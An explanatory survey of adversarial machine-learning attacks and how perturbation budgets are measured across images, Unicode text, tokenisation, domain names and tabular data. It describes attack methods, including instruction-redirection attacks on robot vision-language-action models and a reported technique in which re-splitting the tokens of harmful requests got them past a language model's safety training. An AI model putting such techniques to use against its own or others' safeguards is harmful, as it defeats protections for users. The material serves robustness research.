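Gradient attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit file stores them in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, so it disappears when the attacker saves the image. A change of 0.002 is just over half a step, so saving rounds it up to a full step, about 0.0039. If an attack changed every number in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.002, saving the file would raise the perturbation's L2 norm from 0.11 to 0.22.

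Under L∞, rounding to the nearest step can't push a change past a limit that is a whole number of steps, such as 8/255. But the MNIST limit of .25 is 63.75 steps, so a change of the full .25 rounds to 64 steps and slightly exceeds the limit.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, examined 35 published attack methods and concluded that rounding could spoil the results of 29. They also ran 20 open-source tools and found that rounding lowered the success rates of 14, eight of them by more than 50%. Success could fall from 100% to 10%. Only one of the 14, the fast gradient sign method, could avoid the problem entirely through its settings. This is probably because it moves every number by the full budget, which the user can set to a whole number of steps.

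Those tools are old, and the effect of rounding depends on the size of the perturbation. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding made almost no difference to attacks that change an image a lot. Attacks that look for the smallest change tend to stop just past the boundary between two labels, and rounding can push the image back across it. Rounding therefore matters more in studies that report the smallest successful distance. With a budget of eight steps, rounding moves a number by at most a sixteenth of the budget, so it should seldom matter much.

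Attackers can also choose how to round. Carlini and Wagner round to the nearest step and, if the attack then fails, change one pixel value at a time until it works again. They report that this repair never failed. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as an optimisation problem in which each number can move to the whole value just below or above it, or to one in a wider range. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round up or down.

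Suppose an attack moves three pixels by 0.4 of a step each, all in directions that raise the loss. Rounding to the nearest step erases all three changes. Rounding in the direction of the attack keeps the changes but makes each one 2.5 times as large, so the attacker has to check again that they are within the budget.

Defenders sometimes round inputs on purpose to remove adversarial changes. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces images to a few brightness levels with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. The test model, DINOv2, classified 94.89% of unaltered images correctly and almost none under a PGD attack. Dithering to three levels removed the attack's effect and kept the model accurate on ordinary images. Two levels destroyed too much of the picture, and twenty did not stop the attack.

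Coarse rounding can also magnify a small change. With three levels and no dithering, a pixel at 0.24 becomes 0 and one at 0.26 becomes 0.5, so a change of 0.02 grows to 0.5. An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for pixels like this. Rounding has no useful gradient, but Eykholt and colleagues note that Athalye and others used approximate gradients to bypass early defences that hid the real one.

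### Categories and yes-or-no features

Suppose a feature vector records the day of the week with one-hot coding. Any change of day moves the 1 to another entry, so the old and new vectors are 2 apart in L1, about 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L∞.

If the vector instead numbers the days from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday), the L1 distance from Monday to Tuesday is 1 and the distance from Sunday to Monday is 6, although both pairs of days are consecutive. An L1 budget of 2 allows any change of day under one-hot coding, but only a move of up to two places under numbering. Some software drops one of the seven one-hot entries because the other six imply it. The L1 distance between that day and any other is then 1, while the distance between any two of the other days is still 2.

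Eykholt and colleagues say that norms are not ideal for comparing categories, and criticise an earlier attack framework for relying on them. Counting changed features avoids the arbitrary numbers, since any change of day counts as one change.

Yes-or-no features take only the values 0 and 1. If an attacker flips $h$ of them, the L0 and L1 distances are both $h$, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{h}$ and the L∞ distance is 1. An L∞ budget below 1 therefore allows no flips.

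A gradient attack usually produces fractional values for binary features, and the attacker has to convert them to zeros and ones. Suppose the attack raises ten features from 0 to 0.3. This change has an L2 norm of 0.95, but rounding at 0.5 returns all ten features to 0.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured how much the rounding rule matters on detectors of Android malware. They compared a fixed threshold of 0.5, random rounding (0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%) and their own rule, Prioritized Binary Rounding. These are the attack success rates in per cent, with the better of the two older rules before the arrow and the new rule after it:

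| Detector | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | σ-zero, an L0 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 49.45 → 100 | 94.88 → 100 |
| AT-rFGSM | 26.10 → 68.36 | 78.64 → 85.95 |
| AT-MaxMA | 37.18 → 65.37 | 81.31 → 92.56 |
| PAD-SMA | 8.25 → 36.82 | 69.91 → 79.64 |

The L2 attack gains much more from the new rule than the L0 attack does, as expected, because L2 favours many small changes while an L0 attack makes a few large ones. PAD-SMA looked almost immune when tested with the L2 attack under the old rules, but an attack that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed for inputs of zeros and ones succeeded against it 94.56% of the time with no limit on the number of changes.

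### Text that looks the same

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number called a code point, can represent "é" either as a single code point or as a plain "e" followed by a code point for the accent. The two look identical on screen, but turning the first into the second takes two edits when counted in code points (a substitution and an insertion) and three when counted in UTF-8 bytes.

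Some characters have even more forms. The Vietnamese letter "ệ" has five, because the circumflex and the dot below can each be part of the letter or separate, and when both are separate, they can come in either order.

The Unicode Consortium defines four *normalisation forms* that let programs check whether two strings are equivalent. Normalising a string first splits its characters into their parts and puts the accents in a fixed order. Two of the forms then recombine the parts wherever Unicode has a single code point for the result. Two strings are equivalent if they are identical after being normalised to the same form.

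| Form | "é" becomes | "²" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | one code point | ² |
| NFD | "e" and an accent | ² |
| NFKC | one code point | 2 |
| NFKD | "e" and an accent | 2 |

NFC and NFD merge only what Unicode calls canonically equivalent text, which should always look the same. NFKC and NFKD also merge compatibility equivalents. *Stringalign* (2026) points out that these can differ in appearance and meaning. For example, NFKC turns "10²" into "102". *Data interference* (2025), a study of language collections, adopts NFKC but recommends recording the lost details separately. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for scanned books that uses NFKC only to compare passages and never stores the result.

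For a few characters, all four forms differ. The Unicode Consortium lists three, including the Greek symbol "ϓ".

None of the four Unicode normalization forms merges all text that looks alike. A Latin "o" and a Cyrillic "о" remain different characters, and invisible zero-width spaces stay in the text. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on language models that exploit such differences between what a person sees and what a model receives.

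Some projects therefore add their own rules. *grapheme-kit* (2026), a toolkit for Tamil and Sinhala, applies NFC and then corrects the order of vowel signs. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) applies NFC and removes invisible joining characters before it counts errors in scanned text, so differences in encoding don't count as errors.

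### Three ways to define the distance

The simplest remedy is to agree on one representation and always measure distance in it. This works for images, where a budget of 8/255 means eight steps in the stored pixel values, whatever scale the model uses. It does not help with "é" if the chosen representation is raw code points, because two strings can look identical and still be two edits apart.

Another remedy is to convert both inputs to a canonical form (one representation chosen to stand for all equivalent ones) and measure the distance between the results. Equivalent strings then have a distance of zero, and the triangle inequality still holds. However, the distance depends on which form is chosen. Changing "é" to "x" takes one substitution in NFC, but NFD also requires deleting the accent. The Korean syllable "한" is one code point in NFC and three in NFD, so replacing it with "x" takes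 one edit in NFC and three in NFD.

NFD is not always the stricter choice. Inserting an "a" between the "e" and its accent turns "é" into "eá", which is one edit in NFD and two in NFC.

The choice of form can be avoided by taking the smallest distance between any form of one input and any form of the other:

$$D(X, Y) = \min_{x \in X,\; y \in Y} d(x, y)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of equivalent forms of the two inputs. The next table compares this rule with the two canonical forms. The string "eq́" is an "e" followed by a "q" with an accent, and Unicode has no single code point for the accented "q".

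| Change | NFC | NFD | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x" to "é" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "é" to "eá" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "é" to "eq́" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "x" to "eq́" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the smallest distance, the distance from "x" to "é" is 1 and from "é" to "eq́" is 1, but from "x" to "eq́" it is 3. This breaks the triangle inequality, so an attacker can no longer stay within a limit just by counting edits. Here, two edits reach a string at distance 3 because switching between the two forms of "é" doesn't count as an edit.

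Counting raw edits can also give the wrong distance when strings are compared in a canonical form. Deleting the "q" from "eq́" is one edit, but it leaves an "e" next to an accent, which NFC combines into "é". The distance between the original and the result in NFC is 3. An attacker who counts raw edits therefore has to normalise each candidate and measure its distance from the original again.

The smallest-distance rule does not work for rounded images. When the program saves the file, it rounds values between 99.5 and 100.5 to 100, and values between 100.5 and 101.5 to 101. The two ranges meet at 100.5, so the smallest distance between a saved 100 and a saved 101 is zero. The distance between 100 and 102 is one step, although both are at distance zero from 101.

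One could restore the triangle inequality by defining the distance as the smallest total change over any sequence of steps from one input to the other, where switches between equivalent forms count as zero. For the strings above, this lowers the distance from "x" to "eq́" to 2. For images, it makes every distance zero, because a value can move from 100 to 101 to 102 and so on in steps that each count as zero.

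The smallest distance is also awkward to compute. A text with 20 letters like "é" has more than a million equivalent forms, so a program can't simply compare them all for every candidate. With a canonical form, the program needs only one conversion and one comparison for each. A canonical form is the better remedy for most purposes, as long as researchers say which form they used.

### When the model reads a different form

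A well-defined distance can still mislead if the model receives a different representation from the one used to measure it. The possible combinations are:

| Distance measured on | Model reads | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Raw input | Identical-looking inputs can be far apart |
| Normalised input | Raw input | Some changes are free |
| Raw input | Normalised input | Some of the budget is wasted |
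| Normalised input | Normalised input | The budget matches what the model receives |

Suppose a researcher measures edits after NFKC normalization but gives the model the raw text. NFKC converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, so an attacker can replace "stove" with "ｓｔｏｖｅ" at a measured edit distance of zero, even though all five characters the model receives have changed. Measuring after NFC instead still leaves the attacker some freedom. Letters like "é" can be encoded as one character or as a letter plus a combining accent, and NFC treats the two as identical, so a text with 20 such letters has over a million variants at distance zero.

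In the reverse case, the researcher counts edits on the raw text, but the model reads it after NFC. Splitting an "é" then uses two edits and has no effect, because normalisation recombines the letter. An attacker who knows this won't waste edits that way, but an unadapted standard attack might, and the model will then seem more robust than it is.

Measuring the distance on the same representation that the model reads removes both problems. In an image test, the tester saves the altered image, reloads it, measures the distance on the reloaded copy, and then runs the model on that copy.

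### Robots that follow written instructions

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) give a practical example of both mismatches in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. They attacked models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The attacker alters the instruction once, before the robot starts, and succeeds only if the robot fails the original task and completes a different one that the attacker chose. For instance, writing "put the bowl on the staove" might make the robot put the bowl on a plate.

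Appendix B of the paper defines the budget as a Levenshtein distance of up to 12 characters, measured after applying NFKC to both instructions and replacing every kind of whitespace with an ordinary space. Extra spaces and changes in capitalization still count as edits, as does substituting a Cyrillic "о", which NFKC leaves unchanged. Further rules ban invisible characters and any word that names the attacker's target. The edit limit alone would allow an attacker to change "stove" to "plate", which takes only four edits.

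In simulation, attack success rates ranged from 82.8% to 97.5% across the nine models tested. The nine reported edit distances average about 3.4. The paper calls these distances medians, but values such as 3.7 and 2.6 can't be medians of whole numbers, so they are probably averages.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues then cleaned the instructions before passing them to one of the models, π0.5. They repeated the search against each clean-up step so that the attacker could adapt to it. The edit limit applied to the instruction as submitted, before cleaning.

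| Clean-up step | Attack success | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
| Unicode NFKC | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Whitespace cleaning | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Punctuation removal | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Spelling correction | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Mapping to the nearest known task | 7.4% | 94.2% |

With no clean-up, the study measures distance after NFKC but gives the model the raw text, so full-width letters add nothing to the measured distance. When the model receives the text after NFKC instead, those letters have no effect, yet success falls by less than three points, so the attacks don't seem to have depended on them. NFKC leaves ordinary typos such as "staove" unchanged.

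Spelling correction makes the attacker waste edits. It replaces an unknown word with the closest word in the task's vocabulary if there is a single closest word and it is within one edit, or two for words of five letters or more. The extra letter in "staove" therefore uses up one of the attacker's edits but never reaches the model. Inserted punctuation may still get past the corrector, which treats "st.ove" as two separate words, both too short to match "stove".

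Mapping to the nearest known task goes further, because the model then reads only commands from a fixed list. An attacker can do little against this defence, since the study's rules already require an altered instruction to be closest to the original command once its spelling is corrected. However, the model can no longer take free-form instructions, and its normal performance drops by about 6%. Spelling correction can also cause errors. If the vocabulary includes "pen" but not "pan", an honest request to move the pan becomes a request to move the pen.

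The exact percentages need some caution. For the same model and tasks with no clean-up, this table gives 95.1% success, but another table in the paper gives 97.9%. The attacks also succeeded 8.7 points less often against whitespace cleaning alone than against NFKC, which is odd because the paper's NFKC step ends with the same whitespace cleaning. A perfect attacker should do at least as well against whitespace cleaning alone, by submitting text that is already in NFKC. Some of the differences between rows must therefore come from the search or from errors in the table rather than the defences. The drops to 31.8% and 7.4% are too large to explain easily this way.

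### Different tokens for the same text

A language model can receive different inputs from two identical strings, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains every single letter plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokeniser, the program that splits the text, would normally produce the single token "revolution", but "re", "v", "ol", "ution" spells the same word, and so do the ten separate letters. This vocabulary allows nine splits of the word, and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text.

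The character distance between any two of these splits is zero, so a limit on character edits does not restrict which split is chosen. Steger and colleagues use an edit distance on tokens, in which each insertion adds 1 and each deletion adds 0. Splitting the single token "revolution" into the four pieces gives a distance of 4, and merging them back gives a distance of 1.

A small Llama model was trained on questions about the letters in words, using only the tokenizer's normal way of splitting text. It answered 94% correctly with normal splits, 64.2% with random splits, and 6.1% when an attacker searched for the worst split. Training on varied splits raised accuracy under attack to 69.6% without reducing accuracy on normal text. Questions about spelling are probably an extreme case. On six general question sets, random splits lowered a larger Llama model's scores by about 2 to 7 points.

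*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found moderate losses from random splits. Across 20 benchmarks, the three models tested kept between 73.1% and 93.4% of their normal performance, and the stronger models kept more. A different split can also improve performance. Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people do when they write large numbers, raised one model's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

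Most of those tests were in English, but Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) covered 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. Splitting everything into single characters roughly doubled the loss for Llama and Gemma. These models are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones.

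An attacker can use this only with some control over the tokens. A service that accepts plain text and splits it into tokens always gives the model the normal split, which works like a canonical form. Someone who runs an open model or can send token numbers directly can choose another split. Ghosh and Jyothi cite work by Geh and others in which changing only how harmful English requests were split got them past a model's safety training.

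Unusual splits can also arise without an attacker, such as when developers remove tokens from a vocabulary so that a model needs fewer resources to run. Of the remedies Ghosh and Jyothi tested, further training on varied splits worked best, and doing this training only in English also helped in other languages.

Tokenisers can also differ in how they treat Unicode. *TokSuite* (2025) compares tokenisers that apply NFC, NFD, NFKC or no normalisation. Without normalisation, a vocabulary can contain two tokens that both look like "é", and the model has to learn the meaning of each separately.

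## Functions that enforce limits for each type of input

Many models take inputs that mix several kinds of data. A loan application may contain an income, a job title and a yes-or-no answer, and no single distance suits all of them. An attack on such an input therefore needs a limit for each kind of value. A *constraint-enforcing function* is code that applies these limits by checking, correcting or rejecting a changed input.

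URET, the IBM toolkit behind the domain-name attack, has a separate component for each of six types of value: integers, floats (numbers with a fractional part), yes-or-no values, strings, categories and one-hot categories. Eykholt and colleagues call these components input transformers. Each one defines the changes an attack may make to a value and the limits on those changes, such as a maximum Lp norm for a float or a maximum edit distance for a string. Users can write transformers for other types, and IBM wrote one that alters malware files while keeping the programs working.

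For a single number, every Lp norm with $p \geq 1$ is the absolute value, so limiting each float separately gives an L∞ limit. Enforcing an L1 or L2 limit on several numbers together requires a function that takes all of them as input.

The paper gives each transformer its own enforcing function because "inputs can have multiple representations". This could mean that inputs come in different data types, or that one input can have several encodings. The paper's preceding sentences compare floats with strings, which favours the first reading. The software gives the second some support, since a day of the week needs one transformer if it is stored as a label and another if it is stored as seven binary values (one-hot coding). The attack can replace a label with another label, but with one-hot coding it has to change two entries together, or the result would mark two days or none. The paper describes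 no step that recognises when two encodings, such as the two Unicode forms of "é", represent the same input, so a user who needs that step has to add it.

### One domain name, step by step

The user describes the attack in a configuration file. For domain names, the paper's example allows insertions, deletions and substitutions of letters and digits. It permits three changes in total and three insertions or substitutions, and deletions may remove at most half of the original string. For lfjx.com, the attack then runs like this:

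1. A function written by the user sets ".com" aside, because the attack may not change the ending.
2. The string transformer edits the rest, for example changing "lfjx" to "lfjz".
3. The transformer checks the total number of changes and the limit for each operation.
4. The user's function puts ".com" back.
5. The feature extractor turns lfjz.com into 20 numbers, and URET scores the result.
6. The search keeps the three best names and edits them again, for up to three rounds, stopping early if a name fools the classifier.

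The limit on insertions and substitutions has no effect here because the total limit stops the attack at three changes. The deletion limit restricts changes to short names, allowing two deletions from "lfjx" but not three, and has no effect on names of six or more characters.

The paper gives edit distance as the typical limit for a string, but this configuration counts changes instead. This keeps names within the same edit distance but can stop a search early.

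If URET tries every edit, it scores 324 edited versions of "lfjx" in the first round and fewer than 3,000 across all three rounds. That is a small fraction of the more than 1.5 million names within three edits.

In the paper, higher scores are better. The package's PyPI page, *Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (for Evasion)*, states that URET minimises the score and that the score equals the classifier's loss. Minimising the loss would make the classifier more confident in the correct label, so one of those two statements probably has its sign reversed. Anyone using the software should check whether it treats higher or lower scores as better.

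### Values that depend on one another

A *dependency constraint* links several values within one input. The paper's example is a list of three numbers in which the third must equal the sum of the first two. If an attack changes (3, 4, 7) to (5, 4, 7), each number may be valid by itself, but the list is not.

URET lets the user supply a function for each such rule and runs it after the transformation. For the sum, the function is

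$$(x_1, x_2, x_3) \mapsto (x_1,\; x_2,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

so (5, 4, 7) becomes (5, 4, 9). The function always recalculates the third number, which means the attack can't change the total directly. If it raises the 7 to 9 and leaves the other two alone, the function puts the 7 back.

In their conference slides, Eykholt and colleagues give a financial example in which a total must equal savings plus spending. They also mention features that must be normalised for the model. Suppose three shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 must add up to 1, and the attack raises the first to 0.7. Dividing each share by the new total of 1.2 gives about 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. This correction changes the two shares that the attack did not alter and undoes more than half of the change to the first.

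The domain-name attack avoids this problem because it edits the name itself. The extractor calculates all 20 features from a real string, so the length and the letter counts always agree.

### Rejecting, repairing and projecting

The sum function repairs an invalid input by recalculating one value. An attack can instead reject the input, as TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference* describes for text, or project it onto the nearest input that obeys every rule.

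Suppose that savings, spending and the total are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50 after scaling, and that no value may change by more than 0.10. The attack proposes raising savings by 0.06 and spending by 0.08, and leaves the total alone. The three methods give these results:

| Method | Change to (savings, spending, total) | Sum correct | Within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | (0, 0, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Repair the total | (0.06, 0.08, 0.14) | Yes | No |
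| Project onto both rules | (0.013, 0.033, 0.047) | Yes | Yes |

Rejection is the simplest method and works well for strings and categories, where a search can easily try another candidate. It is nearly useless for gradient attacks on numbers that must satisfy an equation, because a gradient step almost never produces numbers that satisfy it exactly.

Repair preserves the changes that the attack chose, but here it pushes the total 0.04 over the limit. It can also break an L2 limit of 0.10, in this case by raising the norm of the change from exactly 0.10 to 0.17. The program therefore has to check the limit again after a repair.

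Clipping the total back to 0.10 makes the change (0.06, 0.08, 0.10). The total then no longer equals savings plus spending, and another repair returns it to 0.14. Repeating the two steps would never satisfy both constraints, because neither step changes savings or spending.

A projection can spread the correction across all three values. The change nearest to the repaired one that satisfies both rules is (0.04, 0.06, 0.10). A program can find it by alternately clipping the change and moving it to the nearest point where the sum is correct, until the result stops changing. Rescaling is simpler here. Multiplying the repaired change by 5/7 gives about (0.043, 0.057, 0.10), and the sum still holds because the original values also satisfied it. Rescaling can, however, break a rule that involves a product or a ratio.

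Projection needs more mathematics than repair, and some rules make it hard. For example, if a loan must run for either 36 or 60 months, there is a gap between the valid values, and the program has to consider both.

In the URET paper, each transformer enforces its own limits before the dependency functions run. The paper does not describe checking the limits again afterward. If a dependency function can change a value that has a limit, the user should therefore include a check of that limit in the function.

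### Results on domain names

Of the 2,000 names in the experiment, half came from malware-style generators and half were ordinary. Eykholt and colleagues compared five ways of choosing edits:

- Random choice picks edits without scoring them.
- Exhaustive ranking tries every edit and scores the result.
- A lookup table stores the average effect of each edit on 500 training inputs.
- A learned model, trained by reinforcement learning, predicts which edits will help.
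- Simulated annealing tries random sequences of edits for one second per name, and becomes less willing to accept a worse name as time runs out.

In one version of the experiment, the score was the classifier's loss. In the other, PGD first altered the 20 features to produce a target, and the search looked for a name whose features moved in the same direction. A further rule in the second version allowed each feature to change by at most 30% of its maximum value. The success rates were:

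| Choice of edits | Guided by model loss | Guided by target features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 27% |
| Exhaustive | 85% | 56% |
| Lookup table | 45% | 50% |
| Learned model | 70% | 43% |
| Simulated annealing | 62% | 26% |

The target made the three most successful methods much worse and the other two slightly better. Random choice doesn't use the score, so better guidance from the score can't explain its four-point rise. Differences of that size between the two columns probably mean little, including the lookup table's five-point rise.

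In targeted attacks, exhaustive ranking took almost 23 seconds per name, while the learned model took 0.6 seconds. The learned model succeeded less often, but its speed makes it much more practical for adversarial training, which constantly needs new examples.

Eykholt and colleagues used the learned model to produce altered names for training. The classifier trained on these names was 45% accurate under attack, compared with 29% for the classifier trained on altered features. URET also produced the test names, so the name-trained classifier had the advantage of having trained on similar attacks. The test is still a fair one for the feature-trained classifier, because a real attacker has to submit a name.

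The 45% might have been higher with a better attack during training. Eykholt and colleagues had trained the learned model to choose edits against the original classifier, so its edits may have become less effective against the new one as training went on.

The paper gives the classifier's ordinary accuracy as 93% and the number of names attacked as 2,000, but the slides give 97% and 10,000. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment because IBM has kept the names and the classifier private.

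### Feature vectors that no name can produce

The fall from 85% to 56% probably happened because some targets were unreachable. PGD changes each feature as if it were independent of the others, but the features of a real name depend on one another.

Suppose a classifier uses the length, number of vowels and number of consonants of a name made only of letters. PGD finds that raising each feature by 1 would fool the classifier. No edit to the name can raise all three by 1, because adding one vowel and one consonant raises the length by 2.

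The search can only look for the closest match. URET measures this by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

| Edit to the name | Change in (length, vowels, consonants) | Similarity to (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a vowel | (1, 1, 0) | 0.82 |
| Insert a consonant | (1, 0, 1) | 0.82 |
| Insert one of each | (2, 1, 1) | 0.94 |
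| Replace a consonant with a vowel | (0, 1, −1) | 0 |

The highest possible similarity is 0.94, and a name that reaches it may still not fool the classifier. Replacing a consonant with a vowel scores 0, so the search could skip that edit even if it would have fooled the classifier.

Part of the drop may come from the 30% cap rather than from unreachable targets. The cap applied only in the second version of the experiment and could have ruled out some targets or names that the first version allowed. A run guided by the loss but with the same cap would separate the two effects.

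Pierazzi and others described the general problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020). Their "problem space" contains the actual objects, such as programs or domain names, rather than their feature vectors. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Pierazzi's group points out that feature extraction is usually neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker usually can't calculate an object from its features or follow the gradient back to it. In the example above, "lfjx" and "jxlf" have the same three features, and no name has the features (5, 1, 1).

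Pierazzi and others propose a remedy similar to URET's. The user defines the permitted changes to an object and the rules it must obey, and the method then searches for a sequence of changes that fools the model. The search may work on the objects alone, follow the gradient of the features, or combine the two. Pierazzi and others tested the method on Android malware and shared their code only with academic researchers because of the risk of misuse. IBM released most of URET publicly, arguing that attackers could build such tools anyway.

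In a third experiment, Eykholt and colleagues altered the features directly, without looking for a matching name. From the 20 features, they chose 13 that seemed likely to be achievable, let each change by at most 30% of its current value, and allowed the length only to increase. Exhaustive ranking succeeded 65% of the time, but this figure counts feature vectors, some of which may again match no name.

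A cap based on a feature's current value also allows little or no change when that value is near zero. Under a 30% cap, a ten-character name could grow by three characters, but a name with no dashes could never gain one. The second experiment avoided this by setting the cap at 30% of each feature's maximum.

### Mortgage applications

Eykholt and colleagues also tested URET on US mortgage applications. Five classifiers used 13 features to predict whether a lender would approve an application. The attack could change two of seven categorical features, which included age group, loan limit, gender and race.

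Exhaustive ranking fooled three of the classifiers on all 2,000 applications. It fooled a decision tree on 92% of them and a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small trees, on 58%. The successful attacks changed slightly more than one feature on average.

The seven features have between two and eight possible values each, which gives 22 ways to change one feature and 185 ways to change two, so an attacker could try all 207. The search instead kept only the five best applications after the first change, so it may have missed some successful pairs. Simulated annealing did better on the decision tree, with 97%, but it was also allowed a third change.

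Counting changed features gives the same weight to changing an applicant's race as to changing the underwriter, even though applicants have no control over their race. A more realistic attack would need to leave some features unchanged.

### Rules for tables of data

Attacks that ignore the rules of the data produce many impossible inputs. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studied network traffic and phishing websites. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke these rules, for instance by setting TCP flags on a connection that used UDP, a different protocol. A system could discard such inputs without running the classifier. Enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

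Part of that gain may have come from attacks that handled the rules badly. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduces a stronger attack for tables that mix numbers and categories. It uses four kinds of rule: some features can't change, others must stay within a range, each feature has a type, and formulas link several features.

Their starting point was an older version of PGD called CPGD, which turns every rule into a penalty. In one of their examples, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. The penalty is

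$$\min(|\text{term} - 36|,\, |\text{term} - 60|) + \max(0,\, \text{open} - \text{total})$$

A 40-month loan to someone with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. The formula takes the smaller of the first two distances because either term is allowed, and adds the two parts because both rules must hold. CPGD subtracts the penalty from the loss, so each step is chosen both to fool the model and to satisfy the rules.

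A penalty rarely makes two quantities exactly equal, so after every step the gradient attack CAPGD recalculates any feature that a formula determines. It also adapts its step size, carries over part of the previous step and starts from both the original record and a random one.

Each round repairs a record after projecting it, so the record can end the round over its L2 budget until the next round's projection brings it back. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that the repair can also leave other rules between features broken. A separate final test accepts a record only if it obeys every rule, stays within the budget and is misclassified. All other records count as correctly classified.

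When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair step, the attack became weaker on loan data and hardly changed on the other datasets. On the loan data, the accuracy of a network called TabNet under attack rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. The difference between datasets probably depends on how many of the rules are equations, since the repair function can't recalculate a value from an inequality such as "the host name is no longer than the whole web address".

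The full method runs CAPGD first, then uses a slower evolutionary search called MOEVA on the records that CAPGD could not alter successfully. The search keeps a population of altered records and combines the best of them. These are TabNet's accuracies in per cent, with an L2 budget of 0.5:

| Data | Rules linking features | Unaltered | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
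| Phishing links | 14 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Loans | 10 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Network traffic | 360 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Intensive-care patients | 30 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

Tested only with CPGD, TabNet would have looked robust on all four datasets. That result would have been most misleading on the network data, where the evolutionary search succeeded on every record and both gradient attacks failed on all of them.

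Other models withstood the combined attack better. On network traffic, two of the five kept 95.3% accuracy even when Simonetto and colleagues ran the search for ten times as many rounds. Two others kept 94.0% and 40.8% accuracy with the normal number of rounds, but both fell to zero with the longer search.

Even the combined attack misses some records that the model would get wrong. On the loan data, one model's accuracy under attack was 2.2% with a budget of 1 and 7.1% with a budget of 5. With a perfect attack, accuracy could not rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every record that a smaller one does.

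Adversarial training with ordinary PGD helped some models a great deal but ruined others. On the loan data, it raised the accuracy of a network called RLN under the combined attack from zero to 63.0%, while TabNet's accuracy on unaltered loans fell from 67.4% to zero. The test used only risky loans, so the trained TabNet evidently labelled all of them safe.

### One change for many records

In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) looked for a single perturbation that fools a model on many records at once. This is harder when the records must satisfy rules. If debt may be at most 40% of income, adding 5 to the debt is allowed for an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 30, but not for one with the same income and a debt of 38. A rule that parts must add up to a total is easier to handle. If the changes to the parts add up to the change in the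 total, the rule still holds in every record.

Their method minimises the L2 norm of the perturbation and attaches two penalties to each broken rule. If $v$ is the amount by which a record breaks the rule, the penalties are

$$\lambda v + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$$

The second term alone would leave the constraint slightly violated. Suppose the perturbation is one number, $\delta$, that must reach 0.3. Minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ plus a squared penalty with $\rho = 9$ gives 0.27, because moving past 0.27 would raise $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ by more than it lowers the penalty. The standard remedy, called an augmented Lagrangian method, is to raise $\lambda$ by $\rho v$ after each round. The next results are 0.297 and 0.2997, so the perturbation approaches 0.3 without a very large $\rho$.

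Nishad and colleagues tested the method on loans, network traffic, medical data and industrial control systems. Its success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's, and it ran at least 45 times faster than the fastest earlier one. A version that alters each record separately also did well.

The success rate counts every altered record that satisfies the rules and fools the model, however large the change. The method is designed to keep changes small but sets no fixed limit on their size. Its results therefore can't be compared with those of Simonetto and colleagues, who rejected any record changed by more than an L2 distance of 0.5.

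### Learning the rules from data

All these methods need a list of rules, and often nobody has written one. Sheatsley and colleagues offer a way to learn rules from examples, as do Nishad and colleagues. Sheatsley and colleagues use an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, which starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that a real example breaks.

Take two yes-or-no features: whether a connection uses TCP, and whether it has a TCP flag. There are four possible rules of the form "at least one of these statements is true":

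| Possible rule | Broken by |
|---|---|
| TCP or flag | No TCP, no flag |
| No TCP or no flag | TCP with a flag |
| No TCP or flag | TCP without a flag |
| TCP or no flag | A flag without TCP |

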